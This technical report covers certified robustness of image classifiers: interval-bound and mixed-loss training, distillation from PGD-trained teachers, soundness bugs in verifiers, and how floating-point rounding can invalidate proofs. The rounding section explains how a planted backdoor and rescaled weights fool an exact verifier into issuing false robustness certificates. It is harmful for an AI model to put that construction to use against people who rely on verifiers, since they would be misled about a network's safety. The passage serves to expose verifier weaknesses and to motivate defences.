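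A low L_attack does not prove that the ball contains no error. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten 8 for which PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no error at an epsilon of 0.1, but an exact solver found an image in the same ball that the network labelled 2. If L_bound is below log 2 (about 0.69), however, every margin in the ball is positive, so the ball contains no error.

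Training with interval bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The intervals widen with the absolute size of the weights in each layer, so training can narrow them only by shrinking weights or keeping ReLUs switched off, both of which restrict what the network can compute.

### Interval-bound training

Gowal and colleagues train on the loss

κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

where ℓ is cross-entropy, y the correct class and z the list of scores for the unaltered image. The list ẑ is a pessimistic version of z, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. They also merge the last layer with the subtraction that produces the margins. This tightens the bound, because a hidden unit that feeds two scores can no longer take one extreme value in the first and the opposite extreme in the second.

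Training on this loss at full strength from the start is unstable, so the researchers begin with κ = 1 and epsilon = 0, then lower κ to 1/2 and raise epsilon to its target or slightly beyond. Interval bounds need little computation, which allowed the researchers to train networks with 230,000 hidden units.

They measured verified accuracy with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. It rose from the previous best of 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at 0.3. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it was 6.13% at 1/255, compared with 0.1% for a network that always gives the same answer.

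Interval bounds work surprisingly well for such loose bounds. Gowal and colleagues found that the network adapts during training until the bounds are tight. Tighter relaxations also tend to give a loss that is harder to minimize. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares intervals alone with CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with linear bounds. On CIFAR-10, the best verified accuracy for CROWN-IBP is 53.97% at 2/255 and 32.59% at 8/255, compared with 56.18% and 34.97% for intervals alone. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, CROWN-IBP does better, with 22.14% compared with 19.82%.

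### Penalizing unstable ReLUs

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) kept PGD training but made the resulting networks easier for an exact solver to verify. Without this change, the solver proved only 19 of the first 100 MNIST test images robust at an epsilon of 0.1, with a limit of one hour per image. It took an average of 2,970 seconds per image, so most of the failures were probably timeouts.

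Three simple changes made the network much easier to verify. An L1 penalty on the weights raised proved accuracy to 82.17% with only 120 seconds allowed per image. Deleting small weights raised it to 89.13%, and removing some of the ReLUs raised it to 91.58%. The mean verification time fell to 6.43 seconds, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.94%.

They then added a penalty on unstable ReLUs. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, it is

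−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative for an unstable ReLU. With l = −1.5 and u = 2.5, the penalty is 0.99. With l = 0.5 and u = 2.5, the ReLU is always on and the penalty is −0.98. The penalty is smooth, so training can follow its gradient, but it is almost flat for very unstable ReLUs. It therefore acts most strongly on unstable ReLUs already close to stable.

The ranges come from interval arithmetic, which can misclassify a stable ReLU as unstable but never the reverse. A refined version overcounted unstable ReLUs by less than 0.4% in the first two layers of the MNIST networks and by up to 36.8% in the third. The plain version overcounted by 128.5% in the third layer.

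| Data | Epsilon | Proved accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94.33% | 0.49 s |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 89.79% | 1.13 s |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.68% | 2.78 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.93% | 13.50 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20.27% | 22.33 s |

The stability penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster than the simpler changes alone. The 13-fold speedup was on MNIST at 0.1, where the mean time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds.

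The penalty does not bound the loss, so it can make proofs easier without making the network more robust. Interval training soon gave better results at large epsilons. Gowal and colleagues raised the MNIST record at 0.3 from the penalty's 80.68% to 91.95%, and their 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is nearly 12 points above the figure in the table.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

Branch-and-bound verifiers can prove robustness even where interval bounds fail. Training therefore does not have to fully minimize the interval loss, and newer methods use only part of it.

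SABR, a method from 2023, computes interval bounds on a small box near an attack point. For a weight α between 0 and 1:

1. FGSM or PGD finds a point in the epsilon-ball.
2. The trainer moves each pixel of that point, if necessary, to within (1 − α)ε of its original value.
3. It computes the interval loss on a box of radius αε around the result, which lies entirely inside the epsilon-ball.

In the two-ReLU example, FGSM returns (1, 0). With α = 0.2 and an epsilon of 1, the centre of the box moves to (0.8, 0) and the box has radius 0.2. Both ReLU inputs then lie between 0.9 and 1.7, so the margin is at least 3.5 − 1.7 − 1.7 = 0.1. The interval loss is 0.64, compared with 1.70 for the whole ball. But the bound applies only to the small box, so an error elsewhere in the ball would not affect it.

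Other methods mix the two losses directly. The simplest, MTL-IBP, uses

L_α = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_interval

With α = 0.1, the mixed loss in the example is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.60. The mixed loss is expressive, meaning it rises continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. SABR and CC-IBP also use expressive losses; CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss. For α between 0 and 1, a mixed loss can be higher or lower than L*, so a small value does not prove the network robust, and a verifier still has to check the finished network.

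Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

L_α = L_attack^(1 − α) · L_interval^α

This matters greatly in deep networks, whose interval bounds start out enormous. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, measured an average interval loss of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for an untrained 18-layer residual network at 24/255. Even with a weight of 10⁻⁸, MTL-IBP would add about 2 × 10⁸ to the loss at that point, whereas Exp-IBP with a weight of 0.02 would multiply the attack part by only about 2.1. In practice, the trainer raises the MTL-IBP weight and the interval radius gradually from zero.

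### Interval losses against catastrophic overfitting

De Palma and colleagues used these losses mainly to improve resistance to attacks, with provability as a secondary aim. In their first experiment, they trained the residual network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. With FGSM alone, the network lost nearly all resistance to PGD about halfway through training at epsilon 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented this collapse at both epsilons, as did ForwAbs, a penalty they devised that takes less computation. They tried several penalty strengths on the test set and plotted the run with the smallest one that worked, so the result shows that the penalties can prevent the collapse but doesn't show how reliably.

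They next combined the penalties with N-FGSM, the single-step attack with wide random noise, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. On the residual network at 24/255, Exp-IBP averaged 13.67% over five runs, compared with 12.39% for training with 5-step PGD and 15.83% with 10-step PGD. The standard deviations were about one point, so the lead over 5-step PGD is slight. On a five-layer convolutional network, Exp-IBP reached 15.26%, about the same as 10-step PGD at 15.28%.

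The third set of experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network trained for 160 epochs. All figures are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, and the first three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Unaltered images, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 57.46% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 30.15% |
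| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 23.03% |
| Intervals only | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 23.51% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 49.31% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 39.99% |

Exp-IBP beat 5-step PGD training at all three epsilons. At 16/255 and 24/255, interval training without any attack also beat 10-step PGD training. At 24/255 this lead does not depend on the strength of AutoAttack, because interval bounds proved an average of 16.56% of images robust, while the PGD-trained networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper limit on their true robust accuracy, averaged 15.14%.

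Neither figure is far above the 10% that a network would score by giving the same answer to every image. The penalties also greatly reduce ordinary accuracy at this epsilon, although De Palma and colleagues tuned them for AutoAttack accuracy alone and expect other settings to give a better balance.

In training time, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP with a single-step attack were slightly cheaper than 5-step PGD, and 10-step PGD took almost twice as long as 5-step. ForwAbs added little to the cost of N-FGSM. It computes an upper limit on the width of the final intervals by treating every ReLU as if it were always on:

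δ¹ = 2ε|W¹|**1**, δᵏ = |Wᵏ|δᵏ⁻¹

Here |Wᵏ| is the weight matrix of layer k with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and **1** is a vector of ones. The penalty is a constant times the sum of the final widths, and computing it takes a single pass through the network. In the two-ReLU example, each ReLU input has a width of 4, and ForwAbs gives the margin a width of 8. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives 5 because it accounts for a ReLU's output never being negative. A strong L1 penalty on the weights did not reduce the interval loss by a comparable amount.

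The reason the penalties prevent the collapse is less clear. The more plausible explanation is that they make the network more nearly linear within the ball. De Palma and colleagues point out that training with more PGD steps also gives more linear networks, and they measured lower interval losses for those networks. A small interval loss would itself rule out a network that resists only the training attack, because the attack can fall short of the worst-case loss by at most L_interval − L_attack. But in the ForwAbs runs at 16/255, the interval loss was still about 77, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, and interval bounds proved none of these images robust.

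The method fell short in several settings:

- On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalties prevented the collapse of the residual network but reduced its average robustness below 24/255. ELLE, a penalty on non-linearity, did much better at every epsilon. For the seven-layer network at 24/255, Exp-IBP reached 3.25% under AutoAttack and 10-step PGD training 6.15%.
- On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse at any epsilon tested, up to 12/255. Adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.
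- With penalties tuned at 24/255, the residual network lost much of its robustness on CIFAR-10 at 12/255.
- ForwAbs needed very small constants for the residual network, and a value of about 10⁻²⁴ that had worked in one experiment showed signs of collapse in another.

Stopping training early can also replace the penalty. De Palma and colleagues used 50-step PGD to choose the best N-FGSM checkpoints, which averaged 4.34% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 at 24/255. The best Exp-IBP and ForwAbs checkpoints averaged 3.92% and 4.08%. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, the penalties still did better, with 15.42% for Exp-IBP and 14.96% for ForwAbs, compared with 12.80% for N-FGSM.

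### Robust teachers for provable students

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certified ones but are hard to verify. Two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of that accuracy by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both use a PGD-trained teacher with the same seven-layer architecture as the student.

De Palma's CC-Dist compares features, which are the values that enter the last layer. It adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the squared distance between the teacher's features on the unaltered image and the student's features on images in the ball. Since the largest such distance is too hard to compute, CC-Dist mixes the student's features at an attack point with their interval bounds, using the same α as the main loss.

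On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and verified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, ordinary accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and verified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about one point, while verified accuracy barely changed, from 34.89% to 35.05%.

The students were far easier to verify than their teachers. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, a branch-and-bound verifier proved the student robust on 64.4% of images and the teacher on 1.2% at 2/255. At 8/255, the figures were 35.8% and 0.0%. This is much stronger evidence than that of Melis and colleagues, who tested ten images on each of their own PGD-trained teachers. The TinyImageNet teacher was an exception, proved robust on 17.4% of images.

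At ε = 8/255, the training attack for CC-Dist is a single gradient step of size 10ε from a random start. Clipping then puts almost every pixel at the edge of the ball, much as in the large-step version of FGSM training that collapsed for Wong, Rice and Kolter. The CC-Dist student still reached 36.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. The interval term may not be the only reason, because the network and training schedule were different too.

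Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimizes

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α · L_interval

where x′ is the PGD image and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so it always rewards larger ones. The distillation term has a finite target. If the teacher gives one class 90% and another 5%, the best difference between the student's scores is log 18, or about 2.9. The term is not a lower estimate of L*, but it gives the interval loss less to work against.

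The student has to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and matched the probabilities only on unaltered images, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with 42.48% for the teacher. Matching them on PGD images gave 41.64%.

The certified networks in the earlier comparison with AutoAttack came from AD-CERT. Their verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, about half a point or less above the 64.60% and 35.52% that De Palma published for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues also reran CC-Dist at 2/255 with AD-CERT's settings and teacher and got only 59.80%. They acknowledge that further tuning might narrow this gap, and De Palma's higher figure supports that. The ranking of the two methods is uncertain because De Palma's repeated runs have a margin of error of 0.24 points at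 2/255 and 0.50 at 8/255, and De Palma tuned the methods on the evaluation images.

### A claim that PGD training is easier to verify

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10. At an epsilon of 0.006, they verified 67% of images for a PGD-trained network and 1% for an interval-trained one. They conclude that PGD training is better for complex images, and suggest that interval bounds may fail on CIFAR-10 because each image has 3,072 input values.

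The sample of 512 images gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance does not explain the difference. But the epsilons are very small, from 0.001 to 0.008, or about a quarter of a brightness level to two levels. The PGD network was trained at 8/255 and the interval network at 2/255, so the two differ in training epsilon as well as method.

The interval network is also a poor baseline. It did no better than the ordinarily trained network at any epsilon. At 0.004, well inside the range used in its training, it reached 10% compared with 13% for the ordinary network. Other researchers have reached about 56% verified accuracy at 2/255 with interval training on the same dataset, so the number of inputs alone cannot explain this poor result, and this training run probably failed.

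Other figures raise doubts about the measurement. Deshmukh and colleagues report 94% verified accuracy for the PGD network at 0.001. They do not give its ordinary accuracy, which must be at least as high because verified accuracy cannot exceed it. Melis and colleagues' teacher networks, trained with PGD at 8/255, classify at most 79% of unaltered images correctly. Deshmukh and colleagues may have computed their percentages only over images that the network already classified correctly.

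On MNIST, the interval network's verified accuracy rises from 18% at an epsilon of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. For one network, the share of provable images cannot rise with epsilon, because a proof at 0.08 also covers 0.01. Drawing a new random sample for each epsilon could not produce a 60-point difference, so these results are not good evidence against certified training.

### The best attack and verified figures on CIFAR-10

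Researchers have trained the seven-layer ReLU network for both goals, so it allows a direct comparison. The table lists the networks with the highest AutoAttack accuracy and the highest verified accuracy among the results of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues.

| Epsilon | Selected for | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Attack accuracy | 88.64% | 73.62% | not reported |
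| 2/255 | Verified accuracy | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| 8/255 | Attack accuracy | 78.95% | 42.48% | not reported |
| 8/255 | Verified accuracy | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Other architectures have beaten these attack figures on CIFAR-10. The residual network that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with 7-step PGD was already 50.69% accurate under PGD at 8/255.

SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs, reaches 40.39% verified accuracy at 8/255, higher than the 35.84% above, and De Palma notes that additional generated training images improve it further. SortNet is 1-Lipschitz by design, which here means that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore provably robust without any search, because the correct score can fall by at most ε and any other can rise by at most ε. At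 2/255, SortNet's verified accuracy is 56.94%, well below that of the best ReLU networks.

At 2/255, the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the table is 8.42 points above the highest verified accuracy. The two figures come from different networks, so only part of the gap is due to missing proofs. The network selected for verified accuracy is 5.24 points less accurate under AutoAttack than the other network. The remaining 3.18 points are images that it classifies correctly under AutoAttack but that the verifier can't prove robust, so a better verifier could add at most 3.18 points to its verified accuracy. At 8/255, the corresponding figures are 5.79 and 0.85 points.

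The uncertainty is much larger for the networks selected for accuracy under attack. If they are as hard to verify as De Palma's teachers, almost none of their robustness is proven. Choosing the provable network removes most of that uncertainty, but at 8/255 it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 25 points.

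## What can make a proof wrong or uninformative

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function and a set of inputs. The proof supports a claim about a deployed classifier only if the function matches the running program, the verifier has no bugs and the set of inputs is the intended one. The test images must also resemble the inputs the classifier will receive, and attackers must have a reason to change each pixel only slightly. Each of these conditions can fail even when the theory behind the verifier is correct.

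### Rounding in the network that runs

Most verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. They keep about 7 decimal digits in single precision, the usual format for networks, and about 16 in double precision. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Working from left to right in double precision gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 2020.

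Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that much smaller rounding errors can invalidate proofs for networks that nobody has tampered with. They trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues, and used the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For each image that the verifier had proved robust, they proceeded as follows:

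1. They dimmed the image until the verifier could only just prove it robust.
2. They used the verifier to find an image in the ball with almost the lowest margin, which was now close to zero.
3. They repeatedly added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, keeping those that lowered the margin as the real software computed it.

They tried 32 images from each dataset with five common ways of computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the ball that the running network misclassified despite the proof. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

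Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until almost no margin remained, so this failure rate does not apply to ordinary test images. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested unmodified images with a certifier for Euclidean balls. The certifier multiplies the ball's radius by a limit on how fast the margin can change. On three networks with ordinary weights, a PGD search found no error near any certified test image at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Starting from specially constructed images, Murray found errors at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, which keeps about three digits, these radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

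Someone who controls the weights can do far more damage. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision the large numbers cause rounding errors that are big compared with the scores. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a differently classified image within the radius. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

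Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor from the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. One unit in their network adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, while the verifier's solver gets 0, so the unit appears to be permanently off. They added this unit to the small MNIST network whose exact error at an epsilon of 0.1 was 4.38%. The altered network replaces its answer with the next digit whenever the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so every image has a misclassified input within 0.1 of it. The true error is therefore 100%, but the verifier still returned 4.38%.

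More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not fix the problem. A designer could build a network that misbehaves when the sum comes out as 0. An exact verifier would correctly prove that the sum is always 1, but a computer that added the 1 to 10¹⁷ first would get 0. The order of additions can vary with the hardware, so the network could pass every test on one machine and fail on another. Zombori and colleagues conclude that a proof must either cover every order the hardware might use or apply only to one implementation.

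### Ways to allow for rounding

A verifier can keep rounding errors from invalidating its bounds by using outward rounding, where it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three digits, one third becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334, which contains the true value. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues describe their verifier, DeepZ, as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard point out that such guarantees depend on how the network computes its sums. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a lower-precision chip would invalidate the proof or require a new analysis.

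Accounting for rounding can also greatly reduce the number of proofs a verifier finds. In Murray's tests, a GPU verifier from the ERAN collection lost most of its certificates on most of the networks once it allowed for single-precision rounding. Murray's own certifier computes a separate limit on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and the margin must exceed that limit as well. This certifier rejected all the certificates that Murray had refuted and, except on CIFAR-10, lost few others. So far it handles only fully connected networks and Euclidean balls.

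A simpler idea is to leave a safety margin by proving robustness at an epsilon of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error may be larger than the margin. With the backdoored MNIST network, one would have had to halve the claimed epsilon.

Zombori and colleagues propose a defence specific to this attack, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the accuracy of the original MNIST network unchanged. In the backdoored network, the two huge weights no longer cancel, leaving a remainder far larger than 1. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it, and in one such case did so on 98.3% of test images.

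Another option is to make the verifier and the network compute exactly the same function. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of one step size and weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum is then a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum on any machine.

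One can also verify the code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems written in C. ESBMC solved 162, the most of any verifier that gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

### Bugs in verifiers

Soundness, as defined earlier, is a property of an algorithm, so a program that implements a sound algorithm may still contain mistakes. Running the network on a reported counterexample easily shows whether it is false, but a false proof can be discovered only if someone finds a real counterexample.

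The VNN-COMP competition can also miss false proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organizers usually do not know the right answer, so when programs disagree they ask for a valid counterexample. If no program produces one, a false proof earns full points. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 problems in the main track with one result marked incorrect. NeuralSAT had 94 results marked incorrect and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955, although these counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. Vibecheck, a "vibe-coded" program (written by AI to a person's instructions), came second with no incorrect results listed.

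Rounding made even the counterexamples ambiguous. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the permitted set, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026, they required the input to lie exactly inside the set and recomputed the scores with one fixed version of the software.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on problems with known errors that attacks do not find. It describes a 2023 case in which the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every problem in a set based on vision transformers. No other program could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

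To plant an error, they choose a random point near a corner of the epsilon-ball, with every coordinate changed by at least 98% of epsilon. They then train the network with a two-part loss. One part rewards a wrong answer at that point by a score margin of only about 0.01, because a larger margin makes the error easier to find. The other part is PGD training, which removes errors elsewhere. New PGD images kept undoing what the network had learned from earlier ones, so they reuse the images from the last 300 epochs.

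Finally, they discarded every planted error that AutoAttack or PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find. This left 206 of the 260 planted errors, spread over 26 small networks. On two networks where they measured it, a change of less than 0.001 per input to the planted point was enough on average to restore a correct answer.

The benchmark caught three verifiers:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs for networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of values by its mean. Both relied on the same library, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have since fixed it.
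- The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs for vision transformers and for a network with a smooth activation function. The developers suspect a problem in its interaction with the optimizer Gurobi, but the cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false proofs, and no verifier failed on the networks built only from convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLUs. These results are reassuring for the networks in this report, but a verifier can pass the test and still have bugs. The pooling bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

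VNN-COMP has since adopted the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that every problem in the 2025 version has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. Another set in the competition consists of ReLU networks translated from 100 3-SAT formulas, half known to have solutions and half known to have none, so it can expose false alarms as well as false proofs.

### Proofs that another program can check

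A verifier can also output a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds this to the Marabou verifier. The proof is a tree of case splits. Each final case has a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction.

The two-ReLU network from the section on exact verification shows how this works. Its margin is 3.5 minus the two ReLU outputs, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If both ReLUs are on, a counterexample needs 2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 0, while the ball requires x₁ − 1 ≤ 0. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives

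0.5 ≤ 0

which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the certificate for this case. In the other two cases at least one output is zero and the other is at most 2.5, so the constraints combine to 1 ≤ 0. The checker confirms each sum, the derivation of the limit 2.5, and that the cases cover every possibility.

Finding the tree can take hours, while checking a case takes only simple arithmetic. A failed check means the proof is flawed, but the network may still be robust. The main drawback is the size of the proof, because the verifier has to record many intermediate bounds. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports methods for removing unneeded steps. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average. No method can keep proofs short for all networks unless NP equals coNP, which would mean that every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof.

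A user who relies on a proof certificate has to trust the program that checks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of its core soundness. Certificates remove most doubts about the verifier, but they apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so they do not rule out rounding errors in the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

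### What epsilon measures

An epsilon of 8/255 means eight brightness levels only if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Many programs first normalize images by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Only the division affects the size of a change to the image.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25. A change of 8/255 in the pixels becomes 32/255 after normalization. If someone instead applies the number 8/255 to the normalized values, the permitted change in the pixels is

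0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255

or two brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, the best verified accuracies in the previous section were 35.84% at 8/255 and 65.20% at 2/255, so this mistake could look like an improvement of 29 points. Colour channels often have different standard deviations, in which case one epsilon on normalized values permits a different change in each channel.

Clipping must also use the right units. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, valid pixels run from −2 to 2 after normalization. Clipping the normalized values to the range from 0 to 1 would confine the original pixels to the range from 0.5 to 0.75. The attack and the verifier must also use the same clipping rule. If the verifier clips, a black pixel can only get brighter, but an attack without clipping could push it below the valid range. Attack accuracy could then fall below verified accuracy even though neither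 program contains an error.

Preprocessing can enlarge a change to an image before it reaches the network. Shrinking a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels keeps changes of at most epsilon within epsilon, but cubic interpolation, a common way to resize images, can enlarge them because some of its weights are negative. Halfway between two pixels in a row, the weights are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, so a change of 8 levels in the photograph can become 10 levels in the resized image, which a proof for changes of up to 8/255 in the network's input would not cover.

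Definitions of "robust" can also differ in what they require of the prediction. Jia and Rinard require only that it stay the same throughout the ball, even if it is wrong, whereas verified accuracy also requires it to be correct.

### From test images to later inputs

A proof covers the balls around particular test images. If those images are a random sample of the inputs that the network will meet, standard statistics gives the uncertainty. For a share p measured on n images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

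1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

The exact robust accuracy of 90.26% on 10,000 MNIST images has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the long-run figure is probably between 89.7% and 90.8%. The margin would be 2.6 points with 500 images and 5.8 with 100. The difference between two measurements on the same images can be more certain than either measurement. For example, PGD's shortfall of 0.71 points on the 10,000 images has a margin of about 0.17.

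Images left undecided by the verifier can add more uncertainty than sampling does. Ladner and colleagues list a recent CIFAR-10 network with certified training that has a verified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, so the exact robust accuracy on the test set could be as high as 72.62%. By comparison, the sampling margin for the verified figure is 0.9 points.

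The formula does not apply if later inputs come from a different camera or population, or if the researchers used the same test images to choose their settings.

A fast certifier can avoid the assumption by checking each input as it arrives. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most epsilon, and the certifier proves that the prediction is constant within epsilon of the altered image. The original image is within that distance, so the attack did not change the prediction. This does not prove that the prediction is correct, because the certifier does not have the correct label.

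### Changes that the ball leaves out

An attacker may have no reason to limit the change per pixel. Moving an MNIST digit sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can change pixels at the edge of a stroke by almost the full range from black to white, far more than an epsilon of 0.1. A sticker or a new camera angle also takes the image outside the epsilon-ball. Raising epsilon to include such images does not work, because at 0.5 every image's ball contains the uniformly grey image, so no classifier can be robust on both a 3 and an 8.

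The reply is that the ball was never meant to cover every threat. A classifier that changes its answer when pixels change imperceptibly is faulty, and the ball defines this fault precisely enough to prove or disprove that a classifier has it. The same verifiers can also handle some other changes. In one VNN-COMP problem set, a second network generates slanted versions of a digit from a few numbers, and the verifier checks the two networks together. Another set covers camera movements, but Ladner and colleagues give only tiny examples, a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

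### What a report should state

To make a claim of proved robustness checkable, its authors should give:

- the exact weights, the number format, and the software and hardware that run the network, with a statement of whether the proof allows for their rounding
- the verifier's name, version, settings and time limit, and any certificates or counterexamples
- epsilon in original pixel units, the type of ball, the clipping rule, and the point in the preprocessing where the change applies
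- whether "robust" means the correct class or only an unchanged prediction
- which test images they used, how they chose them, and whether they also tuned the network on them
- the number of images that were misclassified from the start, proved robust, refuted and left undecided, so that readers can compute every percentage from the full test set
- the name and settings of any attack, run on the same weights, images and epsilon
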